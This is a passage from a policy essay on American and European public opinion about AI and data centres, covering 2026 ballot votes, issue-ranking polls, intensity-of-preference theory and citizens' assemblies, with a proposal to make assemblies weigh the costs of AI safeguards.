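The campaigns were mainly about the local effects of data centres. When the firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationwide in late October, 23% named higher electricity bills as their concern about data centres, 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and might well prefer voters to be angry about electricity than about AI, but the ranking fits what organisers told reporters.

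So some voters did have AI itself in mind. But "AI harms" could mean lost jobs, fake videos or chatbots that hurt children, and the survey gives no figure for catastrophic risk. Someone afraid of losing control of AI also had little to gain from a local ban, because the company can build in the next county, and her vote would be a protest that didn't make AI safer.

Enough local and state restrictions on data centres could slow AI progress. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If much of that capacity goes unbuilt, slower progress might delay new medicines and lose the United States its lead over China. Nobody voted on those effects, so a politician could not fairly cite the November results as proof that Americans accept them.

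### The measure that lost

The only measure that resembled most AI safety proposals was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the measure would have required an independent professional review, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the city could approve large industrial projects. It would not have banned them. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

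The mayor argued that the requirements would be a financial burden for such a small city and would affect other businesses too. He and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the chamber helped pay for mailers against it. One campaigner for the measure said that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make it sound more burdensome, and that he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only that. The measure would not have applied to the data centre that people were angry about, because the city had already approved it.

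Lundry's results suggest that this happened elsewhere too. He groups the measures by type and gives the restrictive side's average vote share.

| Type of measure | Number | Average for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pauses | 7 | 74% |
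| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure | 5 | 51% |

Without Harwood, support for procedural rules averaged 57%. Sprigg Township in Ohio adopted zoning, its only way to get a say over a planned data centre, with 53% of 627 votes. Five measures in small places are limited evidence, and none of their texts mentioned data centres, which may have left some voters unsure what was at stake. But AI safeguards such as testing, licensing and audits are also procedures. They give voters nothing concrete to picture, and opponents can describe them as paperwork that somebody has to pay for.

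AI polls give the opposite ranking. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, mandatory standards had far more support than a ban. Local voters had a specific building to stop, and the harm they feared was close to home. Stockton University found that 40% of New Jersey voters opposed data centres nationally, while 65% opposed one in their own town. With an AI testing law, the danger is more distant, and a voter might instead notice the higher price or the delayed product.

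Mandan, another city in North Dakota, votes in December on whether to ban data centres outright. If the ban passes, the state's politics will be a weaker explanation for Harwood's result, and the dull wording and the cost of the procedure will seem more important.

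## How AI ranks against other issues, and how strongly people feel

In a referendum on a safeguard, a voter who barely cares counts as much as one who cares a great deal. In an election for office, each voter has only one vote to cover a candidate's views on prices, health care, war, AI and everything else. If she supports an AI testing law but votes on the cost of living, a candidate can oppose the law without losing her vote. Politicians therefore have little reason to act, even if a large majority of voters are like her.

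In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of American adults thought guardrails on AI were important, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if that meant slower development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). AI looks much less pressing when people have to compare it with other issues.

### Ways to rank an issue

Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In its *Most Important Problem* table for October 2026, 26% named the government, 17% inflation and 15% the economy. Advances in computers and technology, the category closest to AI, got 1% or less every month from April to October.

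Answers to an open-ended question mostly reflect what comes to mind first, so AI could rise from twentieth to fourth among everyone's concerns without being mentioned more often. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may simply answer "jobs", which would not count as a mention of technology.

When polls ask people to name only their top issue, a few issues take most of the answers. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day in November considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

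Navigator Research lets people choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, which makes it easier to track an issue that many people care about but few put first. Asking people to rate each issue separately inflates all the ratings, because they can call every issue important. In October, AP-NORC found that 85% of adults counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. On average, people counted more than three of these five issues among the most important. Pew's results show the same pattern, with 84% of registered voters calling the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

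| Question, autumn 2026 | Pollster | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup | 1% or less | Government, 26% |
| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | Navigator Research | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |
| Is this among the most important issues for your vote? | AP-NORC | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Are AI guardrails important? | Quinnipiac | 91% | No other issue to compare |

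The ranking questions are a better guide to what politicians will do, since politicians also have to choose which issues get their time.

### AI's rise during 2026

In Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the biggest increase for any issue in the surveys. AI now ranks level with crime and taxes, but far behind jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of the 39 issues it tested, but found that AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

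Most of the increase in Navigator's surveys came after August. If AI kept gaining five points a month, it would match health care early in 2027, but two months of fast growth during an election campaign are a poor basis for a forecast. The rise didn't appear in responses to Gallup's open question, probably because many people now rank AI higher among their concerns but few rank it first.

Politicians can respond only to the priorities they notice. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. In April, 6% included AI or data centres and 93% included the cost of living. That was a reasonable reading of the public at the time, but it is now out of date.

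Voters who do care about AI may also not know whom to vote for. In a July survey by Pew Research Center, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

AI also ranks low outside the United States. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People rated AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Gallup also asked people in 107 countries in 2025 an open question about their country's biggest problem, and the most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). Both surveys predate most of the rise in the United States, and opinion in the other countries may have changed too.

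### Why a politician may side with the smaller group

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), the political scientist Seth Hill argues that a candidate who simply wants to win may side with an intense minority over a majority. Some voters care about an issue far more than others do, and candidates can be surer of winning their votes. People tend to blame lobbyists or inattentive voters when governments ignore majorities, but Hill considers these explanations incomplete. He builds a mathematical model that excludes them to show that differences in intensity and competition for votes are enough to frustrate a majority.

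Suppose 1,000 people normally vote for a candidate who must take a position on an AI testing law. Of these, 800 support the law and 200 oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would stop voting for her over it, compared with 15% of the opponents. She would lose 16 votes by opposing the law and 30 by backing it, so she does better to oppose it even though 80% of her voters support it.

In general, siding with the minority costs her fewer votes when

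*m* × *q* > *M* × *p*

where *M* and *m* are the sizes of the majority and the minority, and *p* and *q* are the shares of each who would change their vote over the issue.

The size of the majority still matters. If 800 voters support a policy and 200 oppose it, opponents must be more than four times as likely as supporters to change their vote over it to outweigh them. In Gallup's 2025 question about keeping AI safety rules even if development slows, the split was 80% to 9%, so opponents would have to be about nine times as likely.

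A small change in intensity can also be decisive. If 4% of the law's supporters were willing to desert the candidate, instead of 2%, she would lose 32 votes by opposing the law and should back it, although nobody had changed their mind about the law. The rise of AI in Navigator's surveys could therefore matter a lot even if support for regulation barely moved. But ranking AI fifth on a list shows much less intensity than changing one's vote over it.

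Candidates can't learn *p* and *q* from an ordinary poll. Hill argues that voters show how strongly they feel by volunteering, giving money and speaking out. Because these acts take time or money, they are better evidence of intensity than a survey answer, just as a real payment is better evidence of willingness to pay.

How much Hill's theory explains depends on how many people choose candidates by their positions on issues, and political scientists disagree about how many do. To support his case, Hill looked for such voting in the 2016 presidential election. Goidel, Davis and Gaddie, political scientists who reviewed his book in 2023, guessed that most readers would not entirely accept its conclusions.

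### Concentrated costs and a shared risk

AI companies and their investors are a good example of an intense minority. Suppose a testing law would cost each of ten companies $100 million a year and give each of 260 million American adults a benefit worth $20 a year. The total benefit would be $5.2 billion a year, more than five times the $1 billion cost. Each company would still be willing to spend a few million dollars to stop the law, while hardly any adult would give up a weekend to campaign for a $20 benefit.

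People may have far more than $20 at stake. Jones estimates that removing a 1% risk of death spread over two decades is worth about $5,000 a year to each person. But even someone who accepts that figure has little reason to campaign for the law, because her effort would barely change its chances of passing, and she would be protected anyway if other people got it passed.

Giving more weight to people who care intensely seems fair when their intensity reflects what they stand to lose. An engineer whose job depends on a product has more reason to care about a ban on it than someone who has never used it. This argument is weaker for AI risk, because people with a lot to lose from a possible disaster may still feel mildly about it if they have never thought about it or see nothing they can do.

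Ordinary AI users don't appear to belong to the minority that strongly opposes rules on AI. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, as did 57% of people who said they loved it. Some heavy users may even be among the most active supporters of safeguards. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group called Tech-Positive Urbanites, equivalent to about 20 million people across the five countries they studied. People in this group are avid users of AI, are very worried about its risks, and take part in protests and other civic action much more often than average. It is less clear whether they would protest about AI in particular or change their vote over it.

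### Which AI worry ranks high

If AI rises in the issue rankings, politicians still have to work out what people want done about it. When Navigator Research asked people to pick their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% society. The safety category covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so people worried about phone scams would have picked the same answer as people worried about extinction.

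Concern about jobs is easier to identify. In September 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In the Blue Rose survey, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. Those respondents may want compensation and retraining, which a testing law doesn't provide.

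Trippenbach and colleagues designed their October 2025 message test to find out which worries would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Messages about children ranked second, behind jobs, and all three did well, so that ranking depended less on the wording. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons messages had a modest effect overall and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

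The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't require them to sign anything. It also came before the AI incidents of 2026. One of those incidents made the risks seem real to many people in the Engagious focus groups, so existential risk might rank higher if the test were repeated. Even so, the ranking suggests that talking about jobs and children is the easiest way to make people care about AI.

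### Whether support for one safeguard carries over to another

Appealing to worries about jobs or power bills may not build support for a testing law, because the law may do nothing about those worries. In the model of support, *E* counts only reductions in the risk that a person cares about. Tests that prove a self-driving truck is safe don't help a driver who fears losing his job to it, and they may even speed up his replacement.

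| Worry | Measures aimed at it | Would a testing law help? | Would a pause on more powerful AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support | Hardly | It could delay some losses |
| Higher power bills | Making data centres pay for the grid | No | Yes, if companies build fewer of them |
| Harm to children | Age limits, rules for chatbots | Only if the tests cover it | Little, since today's chatbots would remain |
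| Weapons and cyberattacks | Testing, limits on access | Yes | Partly, since today's models would remain |
| Loss of control | Testing, limits on development | Partly | Yes, while it lasted |

A pause has a broader base of possible supporters than testing does, but many of them would have easier ways to get what they want. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with job protections and safety rules. Companies might also satisfy people who are angry about electricity prices by paying for the grid, and those people would have no particular reason to care whether anyone tests the models.

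Concern about everyday harms may still carry over into some support for broader safeguards. Engagious found that people supported testing and incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign about jobs would not have to persuade them to support these measures. It would only have to get AI onto the agenda, where a legislator could add testing to a bill about workers. An agency set up to protect children from chatbots could later check models for dangerous abilities too. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that mobilising people around everyday harms would raise AI's salience and create demand for broader measures against its risks, though their test doesn't show that demand would extend to those measures.

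The danger of weapons may be the most promising link, since testing addresses it directly and messages about it appealed to conservative voters. It also sounds less like science fiction than extinction does.

### Whether more attention leads to better rules

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that making AI a leading political issue, as many campaigners want, would often make AI policy worse. Once an issue becomes prominent, he writes, politicians fit it to the arguments they are already having, and support for a policy starts to depend on the national mood. If AI job losses became a major issue, for example, people would blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause.

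Anxiety about AI may partly reflect anxiety about the economy. In Navigator Research's October survey, 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. Economic unease may not cause this difference, since people who are confident about money may also have better jobs and more use for AI. But if it does, some support for safeguards could disappear in an economic recovery, even if AI became no safer.

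Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking policies. Federal proposals to prevent states from regulating AI failed partly because people who agreed on little else, from Nashville artists to those who fear an AI catastrophe, all disliked them. But these people don't agree on what to do instead. Leicht thinks safety rules for the most advanced models need to be precise, and that heavy-handed ones could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, leaving the public with less influence over AI. As an example of imprecision, he cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he argues suited their campaign against corporate power but was so incoherent that even its would-be supporters defended only its message.

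He therefore recommends settling technical rules through quiet compromise and preparing workable proposals for issues, such as jobs, that will become prominent anyway. In the November 2026 data centre votes, bans did far better than procedural rules, which fits his account.

The opposing case is that industry will write the rules if the public isn't paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions decide policy when an issue has low salience, and that the technology lobby and the Trump administration would favour speed over safety. They cite the American cryptocurrency industry as an example of successful lobbying, and campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns as evidence that public pressure can put an issue on the agenda. Hill's theory supports their argument about low salience, because if few voters would desert a politician over AI, she will mostly notice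 the companies' strong preferences.

Public attention to an issue does not guarantee a good policy or a willingness to pay for it. Climate change has been prominent for years, yet by 2025 AP-NORC found no majority for a carbon fee of even $1 a month.

Leicht admits that keeping an issue quiet delays the public's say, but he thinks elected representatives are entitled to try a solution and let voters judge the result. To people who doubt that companies will ever compromise, he replies that refusing would be a mistake, because it would drive advocates to rouse the public and lead to worse rules later. He also thinks supporters of regulation now have enough money and enough of a foothold in Washington to bargain without a mass movement.

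Leicht's compromise depends to some extent on the public anger he wants to avoid. Companies have a strong reason to accept a careful rule now only if they believe angrier voters could impose a harsher one later. AI has risen in Navigator's surveys, which makes that threat more credible than in 2025 but also leaves less time to negotiate the quiet deal he has in mind before the issue becomes too prominent.

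## Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people much more time and information than a poll or an election campaign gives most voters. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. If people refuse to pay for a safeguard mainly because they misunderstand it, a few days of learning should make them more willing, but it should change little if they understand the safeguard and would rather keep the money.

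### Electricity customers in Texas

The most useful evidence on how deliberation affects willingness to pay comes from electricity customers in Texas. The state required its utilities to take customers' preferences into account when planning for future demand, and between 1996 and 1998 eight of them did so with a Deliberative Poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Pollsters interviewed a random sample by telephone and invited those people to a meeting of one to three days. Roughly 200 customers per poll read briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned panels of experts, then answered the same questions again at the end of the meeting.

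*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reports that the share willing to pay extra for sources such as wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84% across eight deliberative polls. Fishkin calls a shift that large "an earthquake in public opinion" in a book excerpt published by The Texas Tribune (2013).

The sums were small, however. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the median customer would pay $1 to $5 a month for renewable energy before the meetings, depending on the utility, and $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. (A dollar then bought about what two dollars buy now.) For energy efficiency, the median had been zero at seven of the eight utilities, and it rose to between $1 and $3.

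People who had offered a lot tended to lower their offers, while people who had offered little or nothing tended to raise them. Deliberation therefore seems to have turned refusals into small offers more than it made people generous. Luskin and colleagues suspect that many participants learned how much a utility could do with a couple of extra dollars a month from everyone. In the model of support, *E* rose while the price stayed low.

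Learning also made participants less optimistic about renewables. The share who wanted the company to make renewable energy its first priority fell at many of the utilities, sometimes dramatically, while the share who put efficiency first rose at all of them. Participants had heard that large-scale renewable power was still expensive and might be unreliable. An assembly on AI could likewise make people more willing to pay for safety and less keen on the safeguard they favored at the start.

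These answers were hypothetical, and Lehr and colleagues treat the sums as a measure of which options people valued more, not as a forecast of what they would pay. There was also no control group, though Luskin and colleagues point out that nothing prominent was happening in electricity policy that might have changed opinions.

Participants' willingness to pay lasted. More than a year after its meeting, one utility, Central Power and Light, proposed adding 25 to 50 cents a month to every bill to pay for a wind farm. When critics challenged the plan, the company cited a new survey of the meeting's participants, who found the charge acceptable and thought the company might do even more. This was an easy test, because the charge was far below what most had said they would pay, but such follow-up surveys are rare.

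In 1999, the Texas legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Lehr and colleagues attribute this partly to the polls, along with good wind and improving technology.

### A yes with no amount in Ireland

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly asked its members directly whether they would be willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. The 99-member assembly spent two weekends on climate change in late 2017 and heard from 15 experts. Of the 75 members present for the vote, 60 (80%) said yes (Citizens' Assembly, 2018). Even if all 24 absent members had voted no, 61% of the assembly would have been in favour.

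The question specified that the state would spend the extra revenue only on the move to a low-carbon economy, that the 400,000 poorest households would not have to pay the increase, and that the taxes would rise every year. The first two conditions address the objections that the money disappears and that the poor suffer, which defeat carbon taxes elsewhere.

The ballot specified who would pay but not how much. An early draft had included a separate question about the amount. After members commented on the draft, the chairperson, Mary Laffoy, removed the question because she thought the revised wording covered the important points.

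The result helped to change the law. *Deepening Public Engagement on Climate Change* (Devaney, Torney and colleagues, 2020) describes the assembly's climate recommendations as much more radical than many people had expected. A committee of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, took them up, and in 2020 the government put a rising carbon tax into law. The tax was €20 a tonne before the increases began, rose to €56 in 2024 and is due to reach €100 in 2030 (Oireachtas, 2024). A 2021 climate act set a target of cutting emissions by 51% from 2018 levels by 2030 (Oireachtas, 2021).

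A litre of diesel gives off about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so raising the tax from €20 to €100 a tonne adds about 22 cents a litre before value-added tax. Someone who buys 1,000 litres a year would pay about €18 more a month. The members might have accepted that, but nobody asked them whether they would pay that amount. Instead of exempting the poorest households from the tax on fuel, the government used some of the revenue to raise welfare payments.

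Ireland's carbon tax rose every year until 2026, when war in Iran pushed up fuel prices and protests over them brought the country to a standstill. In April, the government postponed the increase planned for May (Government of Ireland, *Government announces new package of fuel supports*, 2026). In October, it cut the tax on heating oil and gas and paused the increases on petrol and diesel, giving up €177 million a year in revenue, according to The Irish Times' *The Government won't raise carbon tax again* (2026). A month earlier, an Irish Times column, *State must hold firm on carbon tax* (2026), had complained that a small group of protesters was effectively dictating policy.

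The protesters may have been few, but the wider public was also much less supportive of higher carbon taxes than the assembly. The Irish Examiner's *Irish people believe in climate change* reports an Ipsos B&A poll of 1,056 adults that spring, in which 80% believed that climate change is real but only 11% supported higher carbon taxes. The poll came at a very bad time for the tax, and respondents were comparing it with more appealing measures such as investment in public transport, which 65% supported. *Ireland's State of the Environment Report 2024* (2024), from the EPA, the country's environmental regulator, reports more support in calmer times, when 51% supported higher taxes on petrol and diesel cars and 91% were worried about climate change. That 51% is still well below the assembly's 80%.

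The Irish assembly helped produce a costly law that lasted about six years, which is more than most climate campaigns achieve. But it did not lead the public to defend the law when fuel became expensive.

### The French convention

France set up its Citizens' Convention on Climate after the Yellow Vest protests stopped a carbon tax increase. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut the country's emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice.

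After months of expert hearings, the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals but left out a carbon tax. Economists would have put one near the top of the list, but the members still took politics into account. They knew about the Yellow Vest protests, and, as the French survey by Douenne and Fabre shows, few people would have believed that a dividend from the tax could leave them better off.

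The members did accept other burdens. They wanted to require owners to renovate badly insulated homes, with public help, and they voted by about 60% to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. In a national poll taken around the same time, about three quarters of French respondents opposed the lower limit. To fund part of their programme, the members proposed a 4% levy on the dividends of companies that pay out more than €10 million a year.

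President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but he rejected the speed limit, the levy and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again, they graded the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

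### Why other citizens may not follow

An assembly changes its members through experiences the rest of the public doesn't have. In Texas, scores on factual questions about electricity rose at all eight meetings, while customers who stayed at home learned nothing from them. Some critics said at the time that the answers people gave before the meetings were the better guide to how the public would react to a higher bill. They were surely right about the public's first reaction. The answers given after the meetings predict what people would think if everyone could spend a weekend at one.

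Assembly members also meet each other, so a member of the Irish assembly who would pay only if others did could see that most of the people around her were willing. A driver buying petrol doesn't learn whether other drivers are willing to pay.

Somebody also listens to assembly members. Texas regulators sat on the panels at most of the meetings, and customers knew that the companies wanted their opinions. Members who believe their answers will have consequences have more reason to answer honestly, as in the tree-planting experiment in Quebec. But being consulted may also make people feel that the policy is partly theirs, which could raise *S*, the satisfaction of taking a stand. The rest of the public pays for the policy without getting that satisfaction.

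An assembly could still influence people outside it if they trust people like themselves more than politicians, and a few experiments have tested this. In 2018, the political scientists Sean Ingham and Ines Levin reported that people who learned a small deliberating group's conclusions moved their own opinions closer to the group's.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together about two dozen voters for several days to study a ballot measure, and the state prints their statement in the official pamphlet sent to every voter. In 2010, a panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure for longer mandatory prison sentences. In an online experiment, John Gastil and colleagues found that reading the panel's statement made voters less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, and one likely reason is that many voters never read the statement.

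The endorsement had an effect in both cases, but neither result shows how much of a household bill an endorsement could offset. Pollsters could find out by telling a random half of a sample that an assembly had backed an AI testing law and varying the monthly cost quoted within both halves. If the endorsement added 5 points to support and every extra $10 took away 5, the endorsement would offset about $10 a month. If it added 5 points when the law was free and nothing at $10 a month, it would not offset a cost of that size.

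In a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that a deliberating group raised political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full. When the government ignored them, support was lower than if it had never consulted the group. This is a reason not to hold an assembly on AI safeguards unless the government is prepared to act on expensive recommendations.

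### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to an assembly decline, and those who accept may be unusual in ways that affect their willingness to pay. In Texas, pollsters interviewed between 39% and 48% of the people they tried to reach, and fewer than a quarter of those interviewed came to a meeting. Overall, just under 10% took part.

The people who attended seem to have differed little from those who gave only an interview. Luskin and colleagues compared the two groups and found a statistically significant difference on 7% of the questions about willingness to pay, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The participants were slightly better educated, slightly poorer and less satisfied with their electricity company. The comparison does not cover people who refused the interview.

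Few of the people invited to a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland volunteered to take part. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people chosen at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, said they could attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers.

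University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered and 49% of the volunteers, while people well to the right politically made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of the volunteers. The organisers partly corrected this by weighting the draw, which brought graduates down to 38% of the members.

Weighting can correct for characteristics that an organiser can count, but not for whatever makes a person give up two weekends to talk about public policy. The Swiss members were also regular voters, and people who put time into public affairs may be more willing to put money into them too. If so, an assembly's results will overstate what the public would pay, even if its members match the population perfectly on age, sex, education and politics.

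Many people want the public to have a say in AI, but few may accept invitations to citizens' assemblies on it because the subject still ranks low among most people's concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 American registered voters, who agreed across party lines that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

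### When AI companies asked the public

AI companies made the first large attempts to bring public opinion into AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. An experimental model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

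The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting democratic input on how AI systems should behave. Meta, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum followed the Deliberative Poll format, with small groups and experts, but took place online.

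These projects were about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could say that it should be impartial or should admit that it is a machine, and the company would do the work. Such rules can make a chatbot less useful, for example if it refuses to discuss medicines with someone who needs information about them. But participants did not have to weigh that loss against a price, and the companies remained free to ignore their answers. The consultations are therefore evidence that ordinary people can write sensible principles for AI, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether people would support costly safeguards.

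In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, consulted the public about a wave of scam advertisements that used AI-generated images of celebrities. Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang about such consultations in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, and 447 of them deliberated online in small groups. They wanted platforms to be liable for what victims lost to scam advertisements that nobody had signed, and the legislature passed a law along these lines within months. Agreement was probably easier because large foreign companies would pay under the proposal.

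### The assemblies of 2025 and 2026

More recent processes have asked broader questions, but with no more attention to price.

| Process | People | Question | Cost or payer stated | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consultation on its rules for model behaviour, 2025 | More than 1,000 in several countries | Which answers should a model give in disputed cases? | None | OpenAI changed some of its rules |
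| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project, from 2025 | About 1,000 in each round, in more than 60 countries | How do people use AI, whom do they trust, what do they hope and fear? | None | The project published the data |
| Citizens' Assembly on AI, French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Which AI issues matter most, and what should society and politicians do? | A tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, with no amount | The organisers published 20 proposals, which bind nobody |
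| Snohomish County Civic Assembly, Washington State, spring 2026 | 29 | How should the county government use AI? | No price in the main recommendations | The county council had agreed in advance to respond |

The Swiss assembly is the most relevant to AI safeguards, and its proposals show how easily a group can avoid the question of cost. At least six of the 20 call for public spending, including on a new federal AI office, lasting research funding, an audit body, a cybercrime task force, and more support for sports clubs, theatre and scouts so that people don't retreat into an "all-AI" world. Each is reasonable, but the published wording gives no total cost, and the only sources of money it names are the levy on providers and a share of the funds that business associations and unions hold.

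In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members' preamble asks for limits on AI's power to decide by itself, but none of the 20 proposals deals specifically with testing or restricting the most capable models. With four days and an open agenda, the members chose to focus on jobs, schools, copyright and fraud.

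The members also said they saw AI more favourably at the end than at the start. This self-reported change is weaker evidence than measuring their views before and after, but it gives some reason to doubt that deliberation makes people more afraid of AI.

The National Civic League, which ran the assembly in Snohomish County, mailed 15,000 letters to recruit members, who spent about 40 hours on the topic over three weekends. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026), the members recommended that people remain responsible for decisions about residents' rights and benefits, and that the county disclose its use of AI, try new systems in pilot projects, and regularly review them for errors and bias. Pilots and reviews take staff time, which county taxpayers fund, and delay any savings from AI. The members may well have accepted those costs,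 but the list of recommendations doesn't include them.

Proposals for larger assemblies are becoming more common. A June 2026 report, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, urges the British government to set up a standing assembly on AI and society. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes furthest, arguing in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Setting the pace of AI means deciding which costs to accept, so such an assembly would need to handle costs much better than earlier ones have.

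### Designing an assembly that counts the cost

Giving assembly members a budget would help most. At $10 a month each, America's roughly 130 million households would raise about $16 billion a year. A testing agency that cost $1 billion a year would need about 64 cents a month from each household. Members who learned this might react like the Texans who learned how much a couple of dollars could pay for. Or they might find that the programme they wanted needed $30 a month from each household, and scale it back. Either way, their answer would show what they support when they know the price.

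Asking assembly members to work within a budget suits questions about funding agencies better than questions about slowing AI development. For a pause, organisers would have to give members a range of estimates, from people who disagree, of what it would delay and for how long. Those estimates would be rough, but leaving them out would be worse, because members would then decide as if a pause had no downsides.

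Who pays matters as much as the amount. Assembly members could compare raising the same $1 billion through a levy on AI companies, a charge on subscriptions, or general taxation, and hear how much of a levy the companies would probably pass on to customers. Taiwan's participants, the Swiss and the French convention all looked first to companies to pay. That may still be the right answer after members have heard the estimate.

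Members should also vote on whole packages. The Irish assembly answered 13 questions one at a time, and every proposal won, usually with more than 90%. It is easy to approve everything when approving one proposal doesn't mean giving up another. Suppose ten AI safeguards would each cost a household $2 a month and 90% of members approve each one. A government still wouldn't know whether members would pay $20 a month for all ten. It could find out by holding a final vote between three or four complete packages, one of them the present arrangement.

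The Texas polls are still the model for choosing witnesses. A committee that included consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial customers approved the briefing papers for each poll. Lehr and colleagues explain that the committees sought balance rather than consensus, so advocates could argue freely. Across the eight polls, 231 experts appeared, most of them only once. The results were still much the same, so it is unlikely that a few charming speakers produced them. Anyone planning one large AI assembly might do better to hold three smaller ones with different witnesses.

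A parallel survey would separate the effect of deliberation from everything else going on. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the members' support for a package before and after, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the support of similar people who stayed at home, then the effect is

(*M*₂ − *M*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁)

If assembly members' support for a safeguard rises from 40% to 60% while an AI accident in the news raises support among people who did not attend from 42% to 50%, deliberation accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The best comparison group is volunteers who were not selected in the lottery, because they were just as willing to attend. The Swiss organisers had about 137 of them on file. Surveying the general public as well would show how much the volunteers differ from everyone else.

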